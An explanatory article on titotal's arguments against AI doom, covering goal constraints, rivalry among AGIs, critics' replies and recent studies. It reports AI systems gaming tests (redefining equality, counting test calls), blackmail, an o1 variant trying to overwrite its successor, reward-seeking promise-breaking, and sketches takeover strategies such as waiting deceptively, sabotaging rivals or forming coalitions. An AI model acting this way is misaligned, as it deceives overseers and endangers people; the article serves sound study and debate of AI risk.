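# titotal's "Chaining the evil genie" and "AGI Battle Royale": two arguments against standard AI doom scenarios

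## What are the two posts, and which picture of AI do they answer?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will kill everyone or permanently take control of humanity's future. The worry is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Much of the debate about this risk has taken place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of the movement's members rank AI among the gravest threats. A pseudonymous writer on the forum, titotal, disagrees with them.

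titotal is a computational physicist with a PhD and nine years in academic physics and materials science, who donates mostly to global health. The scepticism is narrower than it may sound. titotal takes smaller harms from AI seriously and thinks only the extinction risk "massively overblown". Near-term extinction is, on this view, an extraordinary claim, so it should start with a very low probability and needs a great deal of evidence to raise it.

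titotal's case against standard AI doom scenarios began with two posts in 2022. *Chaining the evil genie* (2022), published on 30 August, argued that adding constraints to an AI's goal can make a takeover too hard or not worth attempting. "AGI Battle Royale", published in September, argued that an AI cannot quietly gather power for years, because rival AIs threaten it too. In *titotal on AI risk scepticism*, Grilo (2024) collected eight of titotal's posts in order, starting with these two. When asked which arguments were the most useful, Grilo ranked "AGI Battle Royale" first and the genie post third.

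### The standard story

Both posts respond to a story that appears in much the same form in introductory texts on AI risk. A company builds an AGI and gives it a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips. The AGI is a maximiser, an agent that pursues one fixed goal as far as possible, regardless of the consequences. It always prefers more paperclips to fewer, so it never has enough. To keep making them, it needs matter and energy that humans also use, and it needs to stay switched on, but humans could switch it off. The AGI therefore gets rid of the humans, although it has nothing against them.

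That inference generalises to instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. So changing the goal does not obviously help. In titotal's retelling, for example, an AI with the goal of curing cancer gives all of humanity tumours so that it can study them.

There are two accounts of how the AI then wins. In a fast takeover, it rapidly improves its own intelligence and seizes control within days to months of being built, perhaps with a nanofactory or stolen nuclear weapons. In a slow takeover, it spends years gathering money, influence and knowledge while pretending to be safe. It might, for example, run a bioweapons research team until it can engineer a disease that wipes out humanity. titotal finds the slow version more realistic, and "AGI Battle Royale" deals only with that one, since later AGIs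 hardly matter if humanity is gone within months of the first.

*Chaining the evil genie* is mainly about outer alignment, which means specifying a goal that would be safe if the AI pursued it. Inner alignment is the separate problem of getting the trained AI to pursue that goal. titotal illustrates the difference with a time limit. "Make paperclips for one minute" might be a safe goal, but if the program measures the minute with a computer clock, the AI could hack the clock and give itself unlimited time.

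How much this gap matters depends on which paperclip story is meant. A LessWrong commenter on *The bullseye framework* (2023), titotal's later summary of the whole case, objected that the version in which the AI's makers ask for paperclips misreads the thought experiment. If an AI instead picks up a worthless goal by accident during training, wording the intended goal better will not help, because the problem is inner alignment.

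### Does an AGI have to be a maximiser?

Both posts assume for the sake of argument that AGIs will be maximisers, though titotal adds in a parenthesis in "AGI Battle Royale" that this does not imply agreement. This is a reasonable way to argue, since opponents can't easily dismiss a conclusion that follows from their own premises. The rivalry argument depends on the assumption more than the genie argument does. titotal holds that the genie story fails immediately if the AI is not a maximiser, and that constraints can deal with the problem even if it is. But two AIs with modest or changeable goals have no special reason to fight to the death, so the battle royale is a threat only in a world that contains maximisers.

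titotal set out the reasons for doubting the premise in May 2023, in a post called "Why AGI systems will not be fanatical maximisers". They start from how developers make AI. A machine-learning system has an enormous number of adjustable parameters. A score measures how well the system does in training, and the training procedure nudges the parameters in whatever direction raises the score. A search of this kind tends to settle on a local maximum, a setting from which every small change makes things worse, even if a far better setting exists somewhere else. It also produces habits that scored well in training, which is different from producing an agent that cares about the score. titotal's example is a fruit-picking machine that trains on red apples, learns to pick red things, and is then useless in an orchard of green ones.

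titotal then applies this kind of search to violence, imagining an AI that makes red paint and discovers that cutting off a security guard's arm yields a good deal of red liquid. Its owners delete it. Small, concealed harms might still help an AI reach its goal, and titotal calls that region "Mount Nefarious" and thinks it nearly impossible to eliminate. At the other extreme, killing every human would help a maximiser enormously. titotal calls the region between the two "deletion valley", where each larger massacre brings a harsher response, from the deletion of one program up to governments shutting down the internet. A trial-and-error process cannot cross the valley in small steps, because each step into it ends that line of AIs. titotal compares the process to dog breeding, in which the breeder keeps the docile animals.

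Fanaticism also puts an AI at a disadvantage well before any rebellion. An AI that secretly plans to conquer the world uses computing time on the plan that a less ambitious competitor would use on the job. If the developers are about to replace a red-paint maximiser with a version that makes blue paint, the maximiser stands to lose everything it values, so it has to resist now, however poor its chances, and it will probably get caught. A system with looser goals lets the upgrade happen and receives more computing power.

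Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler have since argued, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), that instrumental rationality does not require an agent, even a maximiser, to preserve its goals. If they are right, this would help titotal's case by removing one of the subgoals on which the doom story relies, but it would also weaken that case by removing one of the pressures that should make fanatical AIs expose themselves early.

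The selection argument's weak point seems to be that deletion punishes only the AIs that people catch. An AI that wants to conquer the world but behaves perfectly until it can succeed earns the same training rewards as a harmless one. titotal answers that a rule against killing more than some number of people is simpler than the same rule with an exception for killing all eight billion, so training should be more likely to produce the simple rule. That may be right, but it is a guess about what training puts inside a system, and titotal already concedes with Mount Nefarious that training can teach an AI to hide what it does.

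The argument assumes, as Grilo's digest records, that AI abilities grow fairly slowly and that world domination is difficult. An AI that went straight from harmless to unbeatable would skip the valley. The argument also assumes that whoever does the selecting dislikes violence, though titotal names three kinds of developer who might breed a fanatic anyway: a military bent on conquest, a company that covers up its AI's crimes for profit, and a zealot for some cause. titotal's later essay *How AI may become deceitful, sycophantic... and lazy* (2025) considers whether AIs will learn to scheme, and its title suggests the alternative titotal has in mind.

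### Two targets and a race

*The bullseye framework* joins these pieces into a single claim. Its starting point is another common argument for doom, which says that of all the AGIs one could possibly build, far more would want humanity gone than would not. titotal replies that nobody picks AGIs at random from the space of possible ones, since developers shape them towards the small safe region. The argument also covers only half of what a catastrophe needs. The AI must want to defeat humanity, and it must be able to. That gives four kinds of AI:

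| | Does not want to conquer humanity | Wants to conquer humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Unable to** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Able to** | "Friendly superman" | Human extinction |

titotal claims that AI will become safe enough not to kill everyone before it becomes able to kill everyone. This bar is deliberately low, since the AI need not share human values in general and may still hurt many people through error or misuse. The two posts, both from 2022, each give one reason for the claim. "Chaining the evil genie" argues that constraints make the bar easier to meet. "AGI Battle Royale" argues that rivalry between AIs makes early, failed rebellions likely. These would be warning shots, which are failed or limited AI attacks that alert humanity to the danger.

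The supports are in some tension, because if training weeds out fanatics, few AIs will be desperate enough to rebel early, and the warning shots may never come. titotal more or less acknowledges this by telling two separate stories. In one, the feared turn against humanity never happens. In the other, AIs are unsafe by nature, and titotal initially gives each AI a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over. Nearly all of them are therefore hostile and weak, some attack, and governments and companies respond. The chance of being friendly rises to one in a thousand in the next generation and one in two in the one after that. The chance of being able to take over stays at one in a billion because closer scrutiny cancels out the gain in computing power.

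That constant is the weakest part of the story. It applies to each AI, and titotal expects a great many AIs. With a million independent AIs, the chance that at least one could take over is about 0.1%, and with a billion it is about 63%. Copies of one model are hardly independent, so the second figure is too high for a world with a few popular models. But for the story to hold, defences must still keep pace with the number of AIs as well as with their abilities.

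A commenter on the forum's copy of the post raised a related objection, that if one AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one, so a story that ends with the weak AI refutes nothing. titotal answered that earlier failures would affect the outcome, because after a rogue AI had killed ten million people, the next one would face tighter security and perhaps a thousand equally powerful safe AIs. This is a good answer if societies react as strongly as titotal expects and the safe AIs are in fact safe.

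Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, made the more basic objection in a LessWrong comment on *The bullseye framework*. Herd thought titotal had argued well for longer timelines and a lower probability of doom, but had missed the core of the case for doom, which does not need a fanatical maximiser. "Something smarter than you will wind up doing whatever it wants," Herd wrote. Herd argued that if an AI wants something slightly different from what humans want, and its capabilities keep growing faster than theirs, humans eventually lose. The AI can be slow and lazy, so long as it outcompetes humans in the long run. Herd cited the extinction of all other human species as a precedent.

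titotal disputed both halves of this. Greater intelligence wins if it gets enough time, but in a short fight the side with overwhelming resources usually wins, much as a gorilla would beat Einstein in a cage. The Neanderthals would have been in a very different position had they controlled the whole planet, known what was coming and been able to wipe out their competitors at will. Nor would a victorious AI necessarily kill everyone. titotal imagines a superintelligent "neutral sociopath" who cares nothing for humans either way, and who might well attack humanity out of self-preservation. Would it bother to vaporise the uncontacted islanders of North Sentinel?

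The second answer does more to show that some people might survive than that humanity would stay in charge. The first answer depends on humans keeping their head start, and titotal was confident that people would not give up control soon and would destroy any AI that came close to taking it. titotal also granted Herd that the post mainly addressed the idea of "imminent certain doom", and that longer-term dynamics are much harder to predict. titotal and Herd still disagree, mostly about whether people will notice in time that they are losing control, and act.

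### "Almost zero"

In a 2026 forum comment, titotal argued that events were settling the matter, and accused defenders of instrumental convergence of switching between a weak version and a strong one. The weak version holds only that some things, such as money, are useful for many purposes. titotal had already accepted this in 2023, adding that a person who wants money for food does not try to collect all the wealth on Earth. The strong version holds that every sufficiently intelligent agent becomes a megalomaniac. Yet people were now releasing huge numbers of fairly capable AI agents, "often unsupervised on the open internet", and titotal thought the share of would-be world conquerors among them was "almost zero", though it was concerning that it might not be exactly zero. titotal also asked whether the pessimists of 2015 would have expected AI to become megalomaniacal before or after it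 began to solve the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics.

This is real evidence against the strong version. Whatever produces mathematical ability of that order evidently does not also produce an urge to conquer the world. But as Taylor (2026) points out in *Misguided power-seeking*, standard accounts of AI takeover concern rational power-seeking, which requires at least a plausible chance of success. An agent that would seize power if it could, but knows that it cannot, has no reason to try. titotal made the same point in 2023, writing that weaker AIs might not want to take over because they correctly see that they would fail. We would therefore expect current AIs not to attempt a takeover whether they are harmless or waiting for a better chance, so their behavior is little evidence about systems that could succeed.

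"AGI Battle Royale" gives titotal a partial reply. If rivals threaten a maximiser, waiting is dangerous for it, so even weak maximisers should already be attacking, despite hopeless odds. If so, the lack of a steady stream of such attacks is evidence that current agents are not maximisers of that kind. It is not evidence about agents with milder ambitions, the kind that worried Herd.

The past year brought some evidence for the weak version. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. They also describe swarms of agents coordinating to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. None of these agents tried to take over the world, so the incidents don't contradict "almost zero". But the agents did pursue the kinds of subgoals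 that instrumental convergence predicts, which fits badly with titotal's confidence that people would keep firm control of their AIs.

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026), a long critique from October, shares titotal's low opinion of the concept, but its objection is hard to reconcile with titotal's. Arepo suspects that the concept has always been defined too vaguely to yield real predictions, in which case no number of well-behaved agents could falsify it. For titotal's observation to count as evidence, somebody has to say in advance at what level of ability agents should stop behaving well. Taylor offers something close to that for one kind of failure. Current AIs can be excellent at hacking and poor at judging whether a larger plan makes sense, so Taylor expects a period, before any AI can make a viable bid for power, in which some AIs carry out dangerous steps of a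 bid that has no chance of working.

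## Can enough constraints make an AI's goal safe?

If an AGI is a maximiser, its safety depends heavily on what it maximises. In *Chaining the evil genie*, titotal describes a game that people tend to play when discussing this. A newcomer proposes a goal such as "maximize paperclips without displeasing humans". A more experienced player answers that the AI will inject everyone with drugs that make them feel pleased. The newcomer bans injections, and the other player has the AI release knockout gas. After a few rounds the newcomer gives up, and both conclude that adding rules is pointless.

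titotal agrees that the game proves something: some AGIs could threaten humanity's existence, and most will have flawed goals. But the players need a further premise to conclude that safe goals are out of reach. titotal calls it the unbeatability hypothesis: however many constraints people add, the chance of a successful takeover never falls below some high level. Nobody in the game checks this. If takeover is 99% likely under the first goal, 90% likely under the second and 80% under the third, the newcomer is making progress and should carry on, like a programmer fixing bugs.

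### Harder, or not worth it

The argument against the hypothesis starts from the fact that every AI will find some tasks too difficult. With training, titotal could probably finish a marathon, but not in under two hours with broken legs. Similarly, taking over the world requires a level of capability, X, and doing so under a set of constraints requires a higher level, Y. Designers can add constraints until Y is far above X and above anything we would call AGI. Smarter AIs are harder to build than dumber ones, so early AGIs will probably fall short of Y. Constraints can therefore make takeover by an early AGI very unlikely.

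The argument offers only temporary safety, because Y stays where the constraints put it while AIs keep improving. An AI that improved itself very quickly could end that safety within days. titotal doubts that this will happen, and adds that even a superintelligence has limits and that designers can constrain self-improvement itself. The argument also requires that constraints raise Y without making the AI useless. titotal thinks they can, because conquest involves many steps, such as disabling the military, that an honest paperclip maker never has to take.

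Constraints can also work by making takeover unattractive to the AI. Subjugating humanity is only a means to the AI's goal, so designers can leave some loopholes open as long as another plan is more attractive. Ideally that plan is to do its job, but titotal would accept an AI that flees to another galaxy and makes its paperclips there.

Three kinds of constraint seem especially promising to titotal. A bounded goal yields no further reward once the AI has achieved a set amount. An AI that wants exactly one paperclip, and has a paperclip machine in front of it, has little reason to take over the world. If its owners want more paperclips, they can run it again. A time limit rules out plans that take too long and limits deception, because an AI that runs for only a month cannot spend 20 years pretending to be harmless. Designers can split long tasks into short ones to fit the limit. Finally,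 a death counter cancels all reward once the AI has caused a human death.

titotal admits that each of these constraints can fail on its own. An AI with a bounded goal might hide and grow powerful so that nobody can interrupt it. One with a deadline might release self-replicating machines that carry on after it shuts down. One with a death counter might freeze everybody in place without killing them. titotal therefore combines the three. The AI must build at most a million paperclips within a year, for under $10,000, without directly or indirectly causing any death or taking more than ten years off the lives of any group of people. This AI has no time to hide, the self-replicating machines would kill someone, and there is no reason to keep humanity frozen after the year is up.

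titotal dares readers to find a loophole, guess the next patch, get around that as well, and then ask whether the final plan is much harder to carry out than the first. Usually it will be. But the dare measures how hard it is for a person to think of a plan, and an AI that is better at planning may not find the tenth loophole much harder than the second.

### When a bounded goal protects

A numerical example shows what bounding a goal achieves. Suppose an AI can run a factory honestly and has a 99% chance of making a million paperclips. Alternatively, it can try to take over the world. If it fails, it makes nothing. If it succeeds, it is certain to make as many paperclips as it has any use for, which we can put at a trillion for the unbounded AI. The expected number of paperclips that count towards each AI's goal is then:

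| | Honest factory | Takeover that works 1% of the time | Takeover that works 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unbounded goal** | 990,000 | 10 billion | 999 billion |
| **Goal bounded at a million** | 990,000 | 10,000 | 999,000 |

The unbounded maximiser attempts takeover even with a 1% chance of success, because the payoff is so large, while the bounded one keeps working in the factory. But when takeover works 99.9% of the time, the bounded AI prefers it too, because it yields 9,000 more expected paperclips. Bounding the goal therefore protects people only while takeover is less reliable than factory work, and it makes no difference for an AI that could defeat humanity almost without risk.

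The philosopher Bostrom (2012) had already described a less dramatic version of this problem in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips makes them, then uses spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each test adds less certainty than the last, but if testing has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests. Because this argument assumes that testing has no downside, titotal's constraints could help. A deadline ends the checking after a year, and a budget means that each test uses up limited money, unless the AI steals the computers it needs.

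titotal has a more direct remedy, which is to ask for success with a probability above some threshold instead of the highest probability possible. With a threshold of 95%, the honest factory in the example is good enough, and further certainty is worth nothing. This does remove the motive for endless checking. It does not give the AI a reason to prefer the factory, though, since a takeover that works 99.9% of the time also passes the threshold, and something else has to break the tie. There is also a cliff. If a strike or a threatened shutdown cuts the factory's chances to 90%, takeover becomes the only plan that is good enough.

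### Counting deaths

The death counter, the most ambitious of the three constraints, is supposed to break such ties. titotal offers several versions that could run together. The AI could check whether each action is more than, say, 90% likely to lead to somebody's death. It could estimate everyone's remaining lifespan before and after an action and add up the losses. Or it could estimate every ten minutes the probability that its actions so far have caused a death that would not otherwise have happened. The count never goes down, so saving five people does not offset killing one.

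The idea is appealing because it is very hard to subjugate billions of people without a single fatal accident. If an AI tries to put every brain in a jar, at least one operation will go wrong, and if it sends hypnotising drones after everyone, somebody will die falling into a ditch while running away.

Making paperclips without trying to harm anyone also causes deaths. A paperclip factory uses electricity and puts trucks on the road. Even a truck that never hits anyone delays other drivers by a few seconds, and such small changes eventually alter who is in which accident. After a year, some people have died who would otherwise have lived, and others have been saved. Read literally, the ten-minute check counts all the extra deaths and ignores the people saved, so almost anything the AI did would trigger it. After that, the AI can neither gain nor lose reward, so the counter no longer deters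 it from causing any number of further deaths.

The lifespan version is less vulnerable to this problem. Nobody can predict whom a delayed truck will harm, so the delay hardly changes anyone's estimated lifespan, and designers could set the limit above the small risks they can foresee. But titotal's combined goal forbids causing any death "directly or indirectly", the wording most vulnerable to the problem. Deciding which deaths to blame on the AI is an old difficulty. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, proposed shutting an AI down when the human death rate passed some limit, and immediately wondered how to tell whether the AI was responsible.

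titotal replies in advance that the definitions of "human" and "death" don't have to be perfect. A counter that recognised most deaths would still prevent annihilation. This is right if the errors are scattered: a counter that missed 99% of deaths would still register about 80 million if everyone died. It is wrong if the AI finds one way of killing people that the counter does not recognise as killing, because then the counter may miss every death.

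### Do constraints fail together?

A commenter called Lumpyproletariat made this into a general objection. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through a wall of red bricks. Adding a wall of blue bricks does not cut the chance to 25%, because whatever gets the attacker through the first wall will probably work on the second. Medieval France could not have made itself safe from a modern army by adding pikemen, archers and trenches. Similarly, human designers will tend to overlook the same things in every constraint they write.

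titotal answered that conquering medieval France in one second, preparation included, is close to impossible for anybody. The comparison also leaves out humanity's biggest advantage, which is that people build the AIs. If the French had had direct access to the brains of the invading soldiers, they could have constrained them quite easily.

The one-second example shows that a single severe constraint can be enough. But another commenter, Mauricio, objected that severe constraints make an AI less capable. An AI that considers only the next minute will be bad at long-term planning, and one that pursues only small goals cannot solve a problem that nobody knows how to break into small pieces. Such an AI may be safe, but the field's central problem is making highly capable agents safe. titotal replied that every application allows some constraints that greatly reduce the risk, and that developers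 have to worry about lawsuits and regulators as well as performance. Mauricio was not sure that this held for large, long-term projects. titotal then pointed out that even a loose constraint greatly changes the AI's calculation. Capping the reward at a trillion paperclips would not hurt the owners, since that many would flood the market anyway, but it would cut the expected value of a takeover by about 50 orders of magnitude. titotal thought a time limit of 100 years would have the same effect.

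This seems too optimistic. The AI would compare takeover with honest work, and a cap far above what honest work can deliver still leaves the AI much more to gain from takeover. If the factory in the earlier example can make only a million paperclips and the cap is a trillion, the AI does better by attempting any takeover with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of success. A 100-year limit also leaves plenty of time for the slow takeover that titotal considers more realistic. Mauricio's objection is strongest against one of titotal's own proposals, that a constrained AGI could hunt down other people's unsafe AGIs in their infancy. It is hard to see how an AI could do that on a small budget, within a short deadline and without indirectly causing a single death.

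Yudkowsky had described the underlying difficulty in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. If designers penalise the plan an AI ranks highest, the next-best plan is probably a very similar one that just escapes the penalty. In Yudkowsky's story, programmers tell an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine, then to drugs not on any list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to advertising. Eventually it seems to behave. It keeps getting smarter until nobody can edit its goals against its will, then notices it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

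Yudkowsky expects this pattern when an AI chooses actions by their consequences, when the world is too complicated for anyone to list all the neighbouring plans, and when the designers cannot state exactly what they value. It does not arise in noughts and crosses, where one can check every square. He concludes that designers should list the actions an AI may take rather than those it may not.

The disagreement with titotal is about whether each new loophole is much harder to use than the last. In the heroin story it isn't, because paying someone to give an injection is not much harder than giving it. The story is a weaker objection to bounded goals and deadlines, which reduce what the AI can gain by any method rather than forbidding particular methods. It is a very strong objection to the death counter, where the AI benefits from any harm that falls just outside the definition. A critic in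 the comments on the Arbital entry agreed with Yudkowsky that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions one by one "looks totally doomed", and so did not expect sensible people to build such a system.

People could also try to use patches to teach an AI a general lesson. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on this problem, raises the question of whether an AI given enough examples could work out most of the restrictions humans want, without simply learning to manipulate the humans. A commenter gave a real example of patching that failed. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, played a naval wargame whose rules were changed to block its strategies, and several times it found a new strategy close to the one just blocked.

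Chris Leong, who also commented on titotal's post, thought that a few well-chosen constraints would do more than many, and expected endless debate between people inventing schemes and people finding loopholes. titotal welcomed both points. People already write laws and look for software flaws this way, and titotal objected only to treating the back-and-forth as a refutation rather than a necessary part of the work.

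### From the written goal to the learned one

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested something like this game, with coding assistants in place of genies. The researchers altered the automated tests for programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could then pass only by cheating, so its pass rate was its cheating rate. The models could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten attempts. The loosest of four prompts told them to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape their code around it.

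On short, self-contained problems, the strictest prompt cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 to 1%, from 92% under a looser prompt. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to performance on the original, solvable problems. These results support titotal on outer alignment, because stating the task better made the models cheat much less. But on larger tasks in real software projects, the stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50%. In Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study, explicit prohibitions similarly reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

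Some of the cheating was a small-scale example of nearest unblocked strategy. Without touching the tests, models redefined what "equal" meant so that every comparison came out true, or counted how often a test had called their code and changed the answer accordingly. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but did not stop these tricks. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Performance dropped relatively little when Zhong and colleagues instead let models flag a faulty task for human attention and stop there. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These results are good evidence for Leong's view that the choice of constraints matters more than the number, and for titotal's view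 that it helps to give an AI a better alternative.

The cheating that remained looks more like a failure of inner alignment, because the instructions were clear and a model can hardly pass two contradictory tests by accident. Another of titotal's commenters, Sharmake, had congratulated titotal on solving the outer alignment problem but warned that training might still produce a "mesa-optimizer", a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers specified. titotal hoped that constraints might help there too, for instance by making it impossible for the system to hack the clock that sets its time limit before the time runs out.

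Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran a small test of bounded goals in *BioBlue*. They asked two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep quantities close to a target while random changes pushed them up and down. The models saw their reward at every step, and it fell if they overshot. Each model played every scenario ten times, for 100 steps each time. Both mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to control, but with two they often did well for a while and then began to push one quantity up without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 10 units, later 15, then 20. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above the target.

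The reward in these tests was bounded, so the written goal was not at fault. That suggests the problem was not outer alignment, but it doesn't establish that the models had learned an unbounded goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open whether the failure was inner, outer or a lack of ability, and one explanation they suggest is that a model starts copying its own recent moves. The models are also small and old. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a bounded written goal produces bounded behaviour.

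The most direct evidence on inner alignment comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. The two normally agree, so the model's behaviour doesn't show which one it is following. To separate them, the researchers took snapshots of o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

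A snapshot from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In separate tests on harmless coding-style choices, the grader's preferences also gained influence over the model during training, while the way it resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. So the late model had apparently not just become more responsive to whatever it read.

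This was a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and the invented documents may have changed more than the beliefs they targeted. But the finding bears on titotal's reply about the French. Developers do have access to the "brains" of their AIs, but in training they shape those brains largely through a grader, and Højmark and colleagues found a model that learned to follow the grader even where it believed the developers wanted the opposite. A model like that might respect a death counter as long as it thought a grader was checking the count.

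## Would rival AGIs push each other to attack early?

An AGI that gets around its constraints still has to defeat humanity, and in the slow version of the takeover story it has years to fix its bugs and gather power first. "AGI Battle Royale" disputes that it would have those years, because a maximiser that threatens humanity also threatens every other maximiser. An AGI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips cannot share it with one whose goal is to fill it with pencils. Even two paperclip maximisers would be enemies if one made metal clips and the other made plastic ones.

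titotal expects a great many of them. If AGI is as useful as people hope, it will spread as machine learning already has, and any new system could be the one that destroys the earlier ones. An AGI that waits too long loses to a rival, and one that attacks too early loses to humans.

### The next version

Many of the rivals would come from the same company. titotal points out that developers keep replacing software, whereas takeover stories often leave a single AGI in place for decades. A new version may have a different goal, in which case version alpha stands to lose everything to its replacement, beta, like the red-paint maximiser whose developers want blue paint. Copies of alpha survive in old installations, but beta has fewer bugs, more training data and earlier access to new research. Alpha has to act while it is still ahead, by sabotaging beta, secretly taking its place or fighting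 openly. Test builds are in the worst position, since their developers are almost certain to alter and replace them.

A small-scale case has already occurred. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a variant of OpenAI's o1 model that lied, schemed and tried to overwrite its successor's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The same page acknowledges that AIs have tried to escape only rarely and in contrived laboratory scenarios, and that they may have been role-playing.

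The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also finds it plausible that a misaligned AI would resist shutdown. Its scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) places three companies within a month of one another and explores what happens if the leader's best model does not "go down without a fight".

### A model of the dilemma

titotal turns the dilemma into a small model. Let P(t) be the chance that an AGI would defeat humanity if it attacked t years after its release. It starts at P₀, which titotal sets at 1%, and is multiplied by a every year until it reaches 100%:

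P(t) = P₀ × aᵗ, up to a maximum of 1

The AGI must then defeat the other AGIs. If there are N of them, itself included, and all are equally likely to win, its chance is 1/N. titotal uses an effective number, which grows more slowly than the real one if early AGIs have an advantage and faster if newcomers do. It starts at one and grows by a factor of b every year, so N(t) = bᵗ. While P is below 1, the overall chance of success is

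P(t) / N(t) = P₀ × (a/b)ᵗ

Each year of waiting multiplies this chance by a/b, so waiting raises it if a is greater than b, whatever the value of P₀. Once P reaches 1, P can't rise further, and each additional year divides the AGI's chance by b.

In one example, an AGI's chance of defeating humanity doubles every year (a = 2) while the effective number of AGIs grows by half (b = 1.5). After 6.6 years the AGI is certain to defeat humanity, but it then faces a war among the equivalent of about 15 AGIs. Its overall chance of winning peaks then, at 6.8%, so that is when it should attack. titotal adds that the AGI need not wait for certainty. With these numbers, a plan with a 50% chance against humanity is better than a certain one if it is ready at least 1.7 years sooner.

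If the two rates are swapped, the AGI's overall chance falls by 25% a year from its initial 1%, so it should attack at once. This is true even if it starts at one in a million. titotal calls this the kamikaze scenario: "A slow growing AI is a desperate AI." If most AGIs were in this position, there would be a continuous stream of doomed attacks. A computer might try to gas its developers, or an ordinary program might fake its own death and flee to the internet.

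The post's text gives the 1% starting chance and the annual doubling in the first case. The other rates here are reconstructions that reproduce the post's result of about 2% for an AGI that sabotages its competitors.

### Ways out of the trap

That AGI starts in the kamikaze position and tries to slow the arrival of rivals. It could attack AI companies with viruses or arrange accidents for promising developers. titotal thinks the most obvious method is to make people worry about AI safety. The AGI would get a competitor to kill a few hundred or a few thousand people, so that humans become wary of new AIs but keep the ones that seem safe.

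Suppose it manages this in year 3 but halves its own odds against humanity in the process, and b then drops from 2 to 1.2. Its overall chance falls to 0.2%, gets back above 1% around year 10 and peaks at about 2% in year 13. If the sabotage takes until year 6, its overall chance peaks at only about 0.6%, even without the halving, so it would have done better to attack at the start. With the halving, the sabotage must succeed within about 4.4 years to be useful.

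AGIs might instead form a coalition and share what they know. If that pushed a above b for all of them, they would wait, attack humanity together and fight each other afterwards. This "AI mafia" could also destroy any AGI that refused to join. titotal thinks this is probably the worst scenario for humanity. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and command more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. The large number of AIs, which helps humanity while they are enemies, would then be a danger to it. titotal expects such alliances to end quickly in betrayal.

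In the last scenario, "crabs in a bucket", one AGI finds a weapon that would destroy humanity and all its rivals at once. It no longer has to divide its chances by N, so it can wait. But the other AGIs know this too, and when one gets close, they help humans stop it. Then the next one tries. Humans could eliminate AGIs one at a time with the approval of the rest, which would resist only measures that threatened all of them, such as shutting down the electricity grid.

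titotal counts that shared dependence on electricity as a possible last defence, since humanity managed without it for thousands of years. RobertM, a LessWrong commenter on *The bullseye framework*, where titotal made a similar point, agreed that losing electricity would not kill everyone but thought it could plausibly kill a double-digit percentage of the population.

titotal expects some mixture of these scenarios, since AGIs will differ in their goals, growth rates and confidence. The prediction common to nearly all of them is that a slow takeover would not look like business as usual. There would be "a fireworks display of warning shots, if we're monitoring for them". Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) have since proposed a framework for that kind of monitoring, which they discuss in IST's *Q&A* on loss of control.

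### When is this reassuring?

Any reassurance "AGI Battle Royale" offers about slow takeovers also depends on the belief that taking over the world is very hard and early AGIs will be quite dumb, so the number of rivals will grow much faster than any one AGI's power. titotal admits that this is probably a minority view among people who work on AI safety.

P₀ doesn't affect when the AGI attacks, but it matters a great deal to humans. If each kamikaze attack has a 1% chance of working, 69 independent attacks give an even chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, that falls to about 0.007%. So the argument that AGIs will attack early is reassuring only if a separate argument shows that they will fail.

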